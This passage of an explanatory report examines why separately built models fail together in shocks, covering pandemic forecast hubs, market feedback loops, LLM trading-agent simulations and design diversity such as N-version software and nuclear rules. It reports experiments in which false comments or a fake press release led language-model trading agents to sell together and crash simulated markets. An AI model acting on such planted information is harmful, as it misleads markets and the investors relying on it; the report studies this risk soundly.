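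The models also fell into groups. When the researchers sorted them into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91, and many pairs had correlations above 0.95. In a looser selection of 58 models, 14 models in one cluster had an average correlation of 0.86. The paper attributes this to similar methods and the same surveillance data. As with Spiro's forecasting questions, some of the correlation would have arisen anyway because every error is measured against the same outcome, so the 0.60 correlation does not by itself show that the models were too alike.

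It also does not show whether the pandemic made errors more correlated, because the Hub has no pre-pandemic record for comparison. Anyone could use the Hub's open data to calculate correlations separately for quiet and fast-changing weeks, which would come closer to answering that question.

As in the French experiment, an inaccurate model could be valuable if it erred in the opposite direction from the others. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) gives an example in which most models predicted slightly too few deaths. One model predicted far too many, and its error score for forecasts four weeks ahead was six times that of the best of the three models compared. Yet it contributed more to the combined forecast than two more accurate models did, because those two resembled several others. A health agency that kept only the most accurate models would have removed it.

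### Failures that people hear about

People are more likely to write about models that fail in a crisis than models that keep working, so published accounts can exaggerate the failure rate. Suppose 1,000 organisations were each using a model in March 2020 and 100 of the models failed. If people wrote about 20% of the failures but only 1% of the models that kept working, there would be 20 accounts of failure and 9 of success. A reader relying on those accounts would conclude that more than two-thirds of the models had failed, although the actual figure was 10%.

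Selection bias is a reason to give more weight to studies that chose their models before knowing the results, or that covered a whole group. The figures for the seven US electricity markets are useful because they include New York as well as California. The Bank of England's survey also included banks regardless of whether they had had trouble. The sepsis study is more exposed to this bias because complaints about excessive alerts prompted it, although the researchers then counted alerts at many hospitals besides the one that had paused them.

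Selection can also make models look better than they were. The most reliable case forecasts in the Hub came from a team that weighted its component models by hand each week. Its ranges were close to the right width in every phase it covered, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The evaluations also excluded teams that submitted too few forecasts, which would remove any that gave up after doing badly. And companies have good reasons not to publicise their failures.

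In spring 2020, a retailer's model trained on ordinary weeks would have predicted too little demand for toilet paper and too much for office clothes, and its competitors' models would probably have made the same mistakes. Fraud models look for payments that don't fit a customer's habits. When shops closed, huge numbers of honest customers changed their habits in the same weeks, so separately built models would all have tended to flag too many payments. This reasoning is plausible, but it needs checking against companies' records, which are mostly private. One retailer's account of its model's failure doesn't show whether its rivals' models failed in the same way.

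### Shocks after the pandemic

None of these studies isolates the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US tariff announcements of April 2025, or any war or energy shock of 2026. The IMF's large upward revisions to its inflation forecasts in 2022 show that human forecasters erred together, but they are little evidence about AI models. Brini's comparison of models that predict price fluctuations treats March 2020 to January 2026 as one period, so its results combine the invasion and the tariff announcements with the calm months around them.

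The lessons of 2020 may not carry over directly, because each shock breaks different relationships. The French electricity model did not use prices as an input. If customers cut their use because of high bills, as many Europeans did in 2022, such a model could adjust only after demand fell, and only as fast as it updated. A model that had adapted well to lockdowns would have no particular advantage. A tariff might lead importers to place orders early, causing a retailer's model to forecast lasting growth from a temporary rush. Several retailers' models could make this error at once, and it would resemble the load models' error after the lockdowns, but in the opposite direction.

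The 2020 pandemic also could not test AI agents based on language models, because organisations had not yet deployed them widely. Even the tariff shock would have been a weak test in finance, because financial firms made limited use of generative AI for critical functions, as the FSB reported that year. If no serious failures came to light that April, the systems may have held up, or few important decisions may have depended on them. These systems make correlated errors in ordinary conditions, but measuring that correlation in a real shock would require records of what many separately built agents did before and during the shock, and of what they should have done.

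A supervisor could collect such records cheaply by following the Forecast Hub's example. Ten lenders, for instance, could submit their models' forecasts every month, sealed if necessary to protect trade secrets. When the next shock came, the supervisor could compare the models' errors with those from calm months, and the records would include models that stayed accurate as well as those that failed.

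## Whether shared errors become shared actions in financial markets

Investors affect one another much faster than lenders do, because investors all trade at the same prices. A fund that sells shares on a mistaken forecast lowers the value of those shares in every other portfolio. The other funds may then have to sell too, even if their own forecasts were right. By contrast, if ten lenders' models all overstate the risk of default, the loans each lender refuses affect the other nine only slowly and indirectly.

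### How selling leads to more selling

Suppose many funds have bought the same shares, partly with borrowed money. Bad news arrives, and the models at several funds recommend selling. Those funds sell, which pushes the price down. The lower price reduces every fund's capital and makes recent price swings look larger, so the funds' risk limits allow them to hold less. They sell more to get back within their limits, and the price falls again.

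For example, a fund might own $100 of shares, bought with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of its own capital. It can hold at most $5 of shares for each $1 of capital. If the share price falls by 1 percent, the shares are worth $99 and the fund's capital falls to $19. The fund can then hold only $95 of shares, so it must sell $4 worth.

If funds like this own a tenth of the market, they sell about 0.4 percent of all shares. Suppose that selling 1 percent of the market's shares lowers prices by 1 percent. The first 1 percent fall then causes a second fall of 0.4 percent, which causes a third of 0.16 percent, and so on. With r as the further fall that each 1 percent fall causes, the total is

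1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.4, the total is about 1.67, so bad news that would have lowered prices by 3 percent lowers them by 5 percent. If the same kind of fund owned a fifth of the market, which is double the share, r would be 0.8 and the same news would lower prices by 15 percent, three times as much. If r reaches 1, the selling continues until something outside stops it, such as a trading halt or a large buyer with cash and no such limit.

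The loop can occur without AI or any mistake. A shared error can make the first fall larger, but r depends on how much investors borrow, which rules they follow and how many other people are willing to buy. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, notes that in October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell. This strategy made sense for a single investor, who could expect to find buyers, but worked badly when many investors needed those buyers on the same day.

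### August 2007 and May 2010

In the week of 6 August 2007, several American hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered losses far larger than any they had recorded before. Different teams had built the funds' models and kept them secret. But the teams had worked from much the same price histories, company accounts and academic research, and many of the funds had ended up with similar holdings. They owned shares that their models rated as cheap and had bet against those rated as expensive.

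Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT did not have the funds' records, so they tested a simple trading rule on actual share prices. Each day the rule bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost about 1.2 percent on Tuesday, 2.8 percent on Wednesday and 2.9 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.9 percent on Friday. The stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in prices does not explain the losses.

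Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. Selling its shares lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying shares to close its short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The similar funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which spread the losses further.

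Friday's rebound suggests that the models had not suddenly become wrong about the companies. Funds of this kind often borrowed heavily, so Khandani and Lo considered a fund with eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, which would have multiplied the daily results by four. It would have lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. It would have finished the week down about 7 percent if it held on, but would have missed the rebound if it sold everything on Thursday. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from prices, so it remains a hypothesis, though it fits the three days of losses and the sudden recovery well.

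The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. A single large sell order in futures on the S&P 500 share index set off a chain of automated responses that erased about $1 trillion of market value within minutes, before prices recovered (Meng and Chen, 2026, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*). Many automated traders normally earn money by offering to buy and sell, but they tend to withdraw when prices swing wildly. With fewer buyers, each sale moves the price more, which raises r.

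The advice to switch a model off in strange conditions is harder to apply in financial markets. A trading firm that turns off its program protects itself but removes a buyer from the market, and if many firms do so at once, their withdrawal becomes part of the shock. By contrast, a hospital can turn off a faulty alert without harming other hospitals.

### AI investors in a run on a fund

The evidence from 2007 and 2010 is about older kinds of software. Most of the evidence on AI agents based on language models comes from experiments without real money.

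In the ECB study by Anand and colleagues, AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. An investor who stays can lose if the fund's investments do badly or if too many others leave. The trial-and-error learners used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well each choice has paid. All of these learners ended up withdrawing, causing a run even when the fund's investments were strong and gave them no reason to leave.

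The cause was a bias in how the agents learned. Withdrawing paid a small, guaranteed amount, while staying usually paid well but sometimes paid nothing because the fund had defaulted. Each default lowered an agent's estimate of the value of staying, so it stayed less often and had fewer chances to correct that estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The agents reached the same wrong conclusion separately, without copying one another or planning a run, much as ten lenders might after the same calm years.

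Agents based on a language model never withdrew from the fund when its investments were strong. When the investments were middling, some withdrew and others stayed, although the agents were identical and had the same instructions. In that range, economic theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone leaving. The instructions gave the agents no reason to expect one or the other, and they formed different beliefs about what the rest would do.

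The researchers then gave each language-model agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. Although the information differed, the agents' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The information gave each agent a reason to expect a particular outcome, and for most agents it was the same outcome. So a supervisor who saw ten funds' agents behave differently in a vague test could not assume they would still differ once real news arrived. The Q-learning agents ignored the extra information.

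### Copying others and reading the same news

Investors can act alike because they copy one another or because they have the same information. Copying can be sensible. Suppose each investor has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time. Two investors have bought because of their clues, and a third has a clue that favors selling. If the price has not yet risen to reflect the purchases, the third should also buy, because two clues outweigh one and buying has a 70 percent chance of being right. But if every later investor does the same, their clues never affect the price, and a large crowd may be relying on two people's information.

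In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated classic experiments on this behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information rather than market trends, and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles. This is the best experimental support for the view that AI would be no worse than people in a market panic.

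Hansen and Lee also found that changes to the experiment could make the models herd when herding was the best choice, as in the example of the two purchases. They note that even this rational herding could matter for financial stability, and that the models had inherited some human biases. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu stressed that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that herding could increase or reduce instability.

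The result also depends on the investors having different private information. In a real panic, ten funds' agents would probably read many of the same reports, prices and analysts' comments within seconds. They could then all sell without reacting to one another. Using a model that acts on its own analysis of the news instead of following other investors gives little protection if the others reach the same conclusion.

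### Seven models and 64 scenarios

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, including Lo, 2026) measured how alike language models trade when they see the same information. Seven models each decided how much to buy or sell in 64 invented situations. The situations varied in how far the price was from the share's true value, where the price had been heading, how much it was swinging and what analysts thought. The researchers asked each model five times and averaged its answers.

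Two good traders should both buy a share that is clearly underpriced, so Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response. They then correlated what was left across all 21 pairs of models. The variance that would remain however many models were combined was 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so combining any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than combining about two independent traders.

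Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, while whether both models came from the same company made no clear difference. This agrees with the exam-question studies, where accuracy also mattered more than the developer. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would. The weaker models may also have given less consistent answers, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

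After the subtraction, the study measures how similarly the models act for reasons other than the gap, not how often they are wrong together. If two models both sell because a price has been falling, that counts as shared behaviour whether or not selling is a good idea.

The researchers then put agents into a simulated market for one share. The share's true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only language models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order reflects how strongly each model traded in response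 to a gap, not its general ability.

In another version, every agent saw eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at between 84 and 96 and sell at 100, pushing the price away from the true value. The average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for a Gemini model. With harmless comments, all three models' orders always did.

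So the same tendency to act alike made the market more accurate when the information was good and much less accurate when it was bad. But each simulated market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture would have helped. All three models followed the false comments to some extent, which suggests that mixing them would not have been enough. The experiment also didn't compare the models with people, who might well have believed eight unanimous comments too.

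*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated crashes in a market with hundreds of language-model agents. In one test, which used a false press release about the company Emulex, 200 agents running any of the three models tested were enough to crash the market in 92 percent of runs. Given a fake headline, these separately developed models usually made the same wrong decision to sell. DeepSeek and Gemini did so every time, and Luna did so 77 percent of the time.

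The agents could also cause a crash without any false news. In a test where the market would normally have absorbed a wave of selling, 600 Gemini agents turned it into a flash crash in 58 percent of runs, and 800 did so in 92 percent, even though the Gemini agents did some buying as prices fell. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also reports that the result depends heavily on which sample of the models' answers is used to set the agents' behaviour. Across a range of plausible samples, the share of runs with 800 Gemini agents that ended in a crash varied from none to all. The experiment therefore shows that such a crash is possible, but little about how likely it is.

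### Similar views and automated selling

Identical opinions are neither necessary nor sufficient for two funds to sell at the same time. Kohli's simulation distinguishes shared opinions from simultaneous selling. In it, AI advisers invest many clients' savings in 20 large American companies. The advisers get their opinions from a few AI suppliers, whose opinions are partly correlated, and Kohli took the correlation from Ross and colleagues. Half the clients also have a rule that cuts their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30 percent have one that halves their holdings after a 15 percent loss.

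Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading lowered the market over five days, and reported the fall that was exceeded in only 1 percent of five-day periods. With one dominant supplier, this fall was 0.62 percent when the advisers managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. Advisers that checked portfolios daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as advisers with the same opinions that reviewed each client about once a month.

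Making the opinions more alike caused large swings in individual shares but did not make the market-wide falls worse. Advisers mostly used their opinions to choose between companies, so those who sold one share usually bought another. The automatic rules, by contrast, led many clients to reduce all their shares together.

The two studies concern different shared errors, so this does not necessarily contradict Ross and colleagues. When Kohli made the advisers wrongly pessimistic about shares in general for five days, supplier concentration mattered a great deal. An error at a supplier serving 80 percent of the advisers lowered the market by up to 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for a supplier serving 10 percent. When every supplier made the error at once, the market fell about 1.2 percent, however many suppliers there were. A shared shock is more like this last case, since all the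 suppliers' models would receive the same alarming news.

Feedback was surprisingly weak in the simulation. In an extreme version, the advisers managed 20 percent of the market, all of them followed automatic rules, and prices fell in proportion to sales. Even then, Kohli's estimate of r was only 0.06, meaning that feedback would make a fall about 6 percent larger. Most of the damage came from advisers selling at the same time in response to the same volatility, rather than from each sale forcing the next. One likely reason for the weak feedback is that these clients did not borrow, whereas the hedge funds of 2007 did. The simulated advisers also acted only once a day, so the model could not produce a loop lasting minutes.

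Kohli then replayed the share prices of past crises with AI advisers managing 10 percent of the market. In 2020, the advisers deepened a fall of 39.7 percent by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, when prices fell over a much longer period, they made the fall 1.5 points smaller because they had sold early and bought again before the bottom. A fast panic therefore seems more dangerous than a slow decline. But real investors with similar automatic rules were already trading in 2020, so the actual prices may include some of the selling that the simulation adds.

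Other models give feedback a larger role. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. In their model, a lower share price damages the company itself, for example by making it harder to borrow, and AI systems then learn from data that their own trading has changed. This feedback loop is different from the forced sales of 2007.

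Part of their estimate comes from how slowly share prices return to the value that analysts' forecasts imply. They acknowledge that prices may also return slowly because investors are sensibly learning new information, in which case the delay isn't evidence of feedback. The range from 0.06 to 0.35 therefore mostly reflects disagreement about what the loop contains, rather than different measurements of the same thing.

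### Whether funds have grown more alike because of AI

Investors' real holdings provide some evidence that they have become more similar. In the United States, managers of more than $100 million in certain securities must report their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F. Meng and Chen compared these reports for managers with at least $500 million, using a similarity score that is 1 if two managers hold the same shares in the same proportions and 0 if they have no shares in common. The table shows average scores for two periods.

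| | Late 2013 to autumn 2016 | Late 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between managers | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Overlap between managers' ten largest holdings | 37.7% | 51.9% |

Similarity also rose to 0.131 in the middle of 2020, about a third above its usual level in the later period.

Similarity in the real reports rose by about 12 percent. A much larger increase in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, 42 percent (from 0.21 to 0.30), has had more attention, but it comes from a simulation that Meng and Chen adjusted to resemble those reports. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* presented the growing similarity in the paper as a finding from actual holdings.

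Even that increase may have little to do with AI, because similarity can rise without anyone trading. Suppose two managers each hold equal amounts of 20 companies, with only one company in common. Their similarity is 1/20, or 0.05. If the shared company's price doubles and the others don't change, it rises to 4/23, or about 0.17. Nearly every big manager owned the largest technology companies, which grew enormously in this period, especially in the middle of 2020. Many investors also moved money into index funds, which hold much the same shares by design.

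Meng and Chen try to rule out these explanations. They report checks that leave out the largest companies and allow for index investing. They also use an instrumental variable, which should make some managers more likely to adopt AI but have no other effect on how similar their holdings became. Their instrument combines how much of a manager's portfolio was in the 50 most widely held shares before 2016 with how similar other managers' portfolios became later.

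This is a weak way to isolate the effect of AI. A manager who already owned the most popular shares would come to resemble other managers as those shares grew, with or without AI. Meng and Chen describe the early holdings as a sign of openness to technology, but they could just as well reflect following the market. A second version replaces the later similarity with Nvidia's revenue but keeps the same early holdings, so it has the same problem. Meng and Chen call their causal evidence "suggestive", which seems about right.

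They also report a correlation of 0.55 between yearly mentions of AI in company filings and the similarity of holdings, and say that a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With at most twelve yearly figures, the usual test puts that probability at about 6 percent. Any two things that grew over the period would also tend to be correlated, even if they were unrelated.

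A preliminary result from Meng and Chen bears more directly on joint failure in a shock. They calculated how much managers' returns differed from one another in calm and turbulent quarters. Among managers that disclosed no use of AI, the variance of these differences was 41 percent higher in turbulent quarters. Among those that did disclose it, the variance was only 8 percent higher, which could easily be chance. So the returns of managers that said they used AI stayed about as similar to one another in turbulent quarters as in calm ones. However, there were few turbulent quarters, and managers that mention AI may also be larger and hold more stock in the same big companies.

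Form 13F can't show whether these funds would sell together. It lists what managers own at the end of each quarter, but not their borrowing, their bets against shares or the trades they made in between. In August 2007 the losses and the rebound took four days, so a quarterly report could have missed both. Meng and Chen describe several crashes minute by minute, but their model generated those figures. To test whether AI makes investors sell together, a regulator would need daily or more frequent records that identify which trades came from AI systems.

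### What hospitals, warehouses and public offices lack

Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) cites research finding that markets are especially prone to runs and fire sales because of strong "complementarities", meaning that selling becomes more attractive when others sell. An investor who expects a fund to run out of cash has good reason to leave first, even when the fund would survive if everyone stayed.

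Hospitals mostly lack such a loop. If separately built sepsis models at ten hospitals all miss the same kind of patient, many patients may be harmed, but one hospital's mistake doesn't make another hospital's patients sicker, because there is no common price to spread the error. Hospitals do share some resources, such as ambulances and intensive-care beds. If nearly every model wrongly recommends intensive care, the beds run out, and even a hospital with a perfect model can't transfer a patient who needs a bed. But a full ward doesn't usually make the models recommend more admissions, so r stays small.

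Similarly, if several cities' models wrongly flag honest benefit claims as fraud, the errors can be widespread and terrible for the people concerned. The wrongly flagged claims may also delay everyone else's, but refusals in one city don't cause more refusals in another.

Supply chains have a stronger feedback loop. Suppose ten retailers each need 100 pallets of a product, but the manufacturer can supply only 800, so it sends each of them 80. Their ordering models may respond to the shortfall by ordering 120 each next time. The manufacturer then receives orders for 1,200 pallets, although shoppers still want only 1,000. If it rations again, the models may order even more. But this loop takes weeks, and it ends when the warehouses are full. Retailers also have time to call the manufacturer and find out that the extra demand isn't real.

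Borrowing makes a selling loop harder to stop because a fund that must repay a lender may have to sell before prices recover. A fund that owns its shares outright can wait out a bad week. Speed also makes the loop harder to stop, since it can leave people no time to judge what is happening before the next sale. American exchanges halt trading when the market falls 7 percent in a day, partly to give people that time.

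The ten lenders fall between a hospital and a stock market, because their refusals reinforce each other, but slowly. If they all stop making mortgages, fewer people can buy homes, and house prices fall. Existing loans then have less security behind them, which makes every lender's model more likely to refuse new ones. Banks also rely heavily on borrowed money, so losses can force them to lend less. This takes months rather than minutes, so a government has time to step in, as the UK did in 2020 when it guaranteed emergency loans to businesses.

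## Whether deliberate diversity prevents joint failure

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that all teams work in the same way, so a case that is hard for one team is hard for the rest. Forced diversity tries to change this by having teams use different methods, data or functions. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to teams with different methods and found that two such systems could in theory fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

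### Methods that find different cases hard

Let θA(x) be the probability that a system built by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) the same for method B. If the teams work separately, both systems fail on x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If A and B are the same method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

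For example, method A might fit a model to repayment records, while method B uses the money going into and out of an applicant's bank account. The failure rates in the table are invented.

| Applicants | Share | A fails | B fails | Two A models both fail | One A and one B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| On temporary layoff | 10% | 50% | 2% | 25% | 1% |
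| With a new business | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.04% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 6% | 6% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

Two independent models that each failed on 6 percent of applicants would both fail on 0.36 percent. The mixed pair fails together less often than that because the covariance between the two models' failures is negative, at about −0.0015.

Suppose a pandemic raises the share of applicants on temporary layoff to 50 percent and cuts the share of ordinary applicants to 40 percent. Two A models would fail together on 12.5 percent of applicants, and the mixed pair on only 0.6 percent. The mixed pair's advantage depends on method B still judging people on layoff well. If the pandemic made B fail on half of them too, the mixed pair would fail together on 12.6 percent, and using two methods would not help.

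Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that joint failure disappears only if, for every input, at least one of the methods never fails. They also note that developers who never meet can have the same blind spots because they went to similar schools and used the same reference books. Popov and Littlewood thought the covariance was unlikely to be negative in practice.

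Mixing methods has a more modest advantage even without a negative covariance. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair's joint failure rate is at most the average of the rates for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still be higher than the lower of those two rates. If A fails on 1 percent of every kind of case and B on 10 percent, two A models fail together once in 10,000 cases and a mixed pair once in 1,000.

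### Choosing a method without knowing which is best

Forced diversity also protects against a bad choice of method. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) studies pairs of systems in which only one has to work. Such a pair never fails more often than its better member, so it can miss a reliability target only if both members miss it. If the two projects' results are independent, a buyer who wants to be 90 percent sure that the pair will meet the target needs only a 68 percent chance that each system will.

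Suppose one method is ten times as likely as another to miss the target, and developers choose the better method 70 percent of the time. The chance that both systems miss is then 37 percent higher if two developers choose freely than if a rule makes them use different methods. Free choice is safer only if developers choose the better method more than 76 percent of the time. Lenders know which methods work well in calm years, but they can be much less sure which will work in a pandemic.

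However, this calculation assumes that the quality of one system is independent of the quality of the other. That assumption fails when lenders all train their models on the same calm years, because the gap in the data that makes one model bad in a pandemic probably makes the others bad too.

Popov and colleagues also looked at real solutions to a mathematical programming problem, 217 in C and 29 in Pascal. About 1.6 percent of the pairs with one program in each language failed together at least once, compared with 2.3 percent of pairs formed regardless of language. Part of this gain probably came from the Pascal programs being better in general, since only 10 percent of them had shown any failures, compared with 21 percent of the C programs.

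### Which differences helped AI-written programs

Researchers can easily have language models write the same program many times, so they can now test many kinds of diversity at once. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 problems from programming contests. The models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed three basic tests and formed voting groups from the rest.

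They calculated how much a majority vote would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently, and what share of that improvement the vote actually achieved. The table gives this share for groups of three programs.

| What varied | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of instruction | 41% | 44% |

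Changing the model helped most, and changing the instructions barely helped. A lender that asks one model the same question in several ways should therefore not count the answers as separate opinions. In groups of five, the share was 24 percent with one model and still 44 percent with a mixture.

No mixture was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Voting in groups of five raised average reliability across all programs from 0.88 to 0.91.

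The programs' failures were probably only slightly more correlated on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allowed, than on ordinary tests. On ordinary tests, the number of shared failures averaged 2.04 standard deviations above what we would expect if the programs failed independently. On edge cases, it averaged 3.39 above. But this score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. That alone would raise the score by nearly half, and the total rise was two-thirds.

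Stronger models had less in common with the other models, the opposite of what researchers found with exam questions. One likely reason is that the strong models avoided simple mistakes that several weaker ones made. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly. The twelve models did not include the largest available, so the result may not hold among the best systems of 2026.

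Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of them wrongly relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, instead of the positions of the values. Under slightly different conditions, programs like these might all fail on the same input.

Earlier research on image recognition also found that some differences between models matter more than others. In 2021 Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk reported that the more two models' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors became. For instance, one model might learn from labelled photographs and another from photographs with captions. They found that when training differed this much, even a much less accurate model could improve a more accurate one.

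### Training different models on the same records

Ten lenders that share one set of records could still train ten different models on it. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when this would ensure that no one is misjudged by all ten models.

If a model's error comes from its random seed, training another model with a new seed may avoid it. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods that are stable in a particular sense. With the seed fixed, the prediction for a given person must rarely change when a different random sample of records from the same population replaces the original one. Let ρ be the chance that it does change, and let q be the chance that a single model misjudges the person, which must be less than one half. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the chance that all k models misjudge her is at most

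(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the chance that ten models all misjudge her is at most about six in a million. But this guarantee may fail for up to 10 percent of possible samples. If the lenders' shared records are one of those samples, it covers none of the ten models.

New random seeds can't add information that the records lack. Suppose one sound borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual finances. A random sample of 1,000 sound borrowers has about a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and if it includes nobody, all ten models may refuse everyone in the group. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take a sample of about 4,600 sound borrowers. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

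A shock is worse, because these proofs assume that the people being judged come from the same population as the people in the records. However many records there are from years without a lockdown, none will include someone who lost work because of one.

Lenders could also divide the records among themselves. Each would have a weaker model, but two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on all the records fails. The proof of this assumes that some rule available to the models would classify every case correctly. No such rule exists for borrowers, since two people with identical files may behave differently. The records also come from a calm decade, so neither half would include a pandemic.

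Sharing a foundation model adds another common source of error. For example, a foundation model might be equally likely to be good or bad, with models adapted from a good one having a 5 percent chance of misjudging a particular applicant and models adapted from a bad one having a 45 percent chance. If ten lenders each used a separately developed foundation model, all ten would misjudge her about once in a million times. If they shared one, this would happen about 180 times as often, and repeating only the adaptation would not fix a bad foundation model.

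### Several versions or one good one

In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued that building several versions of a system can be a better use of money than building one good version, even if the versions' failures are not fully independent.

In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three voting programs failed less than one-fifteenth as often as single programs. To match that, a single program built with the same money would have to be more than fifteen times as reliable as the average one. It would have to be even more reliable to match a pair in which only one program needs to work. Popov and colleagues calculated that pairs with one program from each university failed together 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only one sixty-fourth as often as the average program failed. The comparison with the average program should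 matter more to a buyer who is deciding whether to pay for a second program.

However, more testing or better developers might achieve as much as deliberate diversity. Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, and a buyer who could identify one of those in advance would have little need for a second. Popov and colleagues also warn against assuming that these ratios hold elsewhere. If each university's programs were 100 times as reliable, a mixed pair would fail together once in ten million cases if its improvement over a single program stayed the same, but once in a billion if the ratio of its joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence stayed the same.

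GPT-OSS's result supports the case for one good system, at least when the buyer can tell which system is best. Lenders can usually tell in calm years, but they can't know before an unfamiliar shock which system will handle it best. Hatton's argument is therefore stronger for rare emergencies than for everyday lending.

### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear regulators require designers to plan for systems failing together, even without proof that they will. Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1993, the designer of a digital reactor protection system must assume that a common-mode failure has disabled it, then check whether the plant could still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If the plant couldn't cope with one, it needs another means of protection that the same failure is unlikely to disable.

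The commission's 1994 guide to this analysis distinguishes six kinds of diversity, in design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. With diverse signals, one system might respond to pressure and another to temperature. With diverse functions, one might drop control rods into the reactor while another injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Equipment diversity can mean buying hardware from different manufacturers.

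Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, advised British nuclear operators to keep development teams separate and then add any other difference between the systems that was cheap, might plausibly help and had no obvious side effects. Experts generally thought that giving two systems different functions would help much more than writing the same design in two programming languages, but no statistics existed to confirm this. There were too many possible combinations to test, and a practice that worked in one project might not work in another.

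They also warned that different programs can fail together if they run on identical computers. In an emergency, unusual events may arrive so fast that they overload both computers at once. Ten different lending models could likewise fail together if a surge in applications overloaded the one cloud service they all ran on.

### Backups for an AI model

A lender could adopt the nuclear approach by assuming that its model has failed and checking what it could still do without the model. It wouldn't need to estimate any correlations first. The table lists some possible backups and what might disable them in the same shock.

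| Backup | Example | What might disable it |
|---|---|---|
| A different data source | A model that reads bank transactions | Relief payments that make a lost income look steady |
| A simple rule | A small loan for anyone who has paid on time for two years | Credit files that show unpaid loans as current |
| A trained person | An officer who calls the applicant's employer | Illness, or too many applications |
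| A safe default | Three more months to repay an existing loan | A lender that runs short of cash |

A simple rule may be less accurate than a model in ordinary conditions but still useful in a shock. The French electricity model that treated every day as a Saturday is an example. Staff can also see what a simple rule depends on. A manager who learns that credit files have become misleading can tell at once that the rule in the table no longer works, but would find it much harder to trace the effect on a model with hundreds of inputs.

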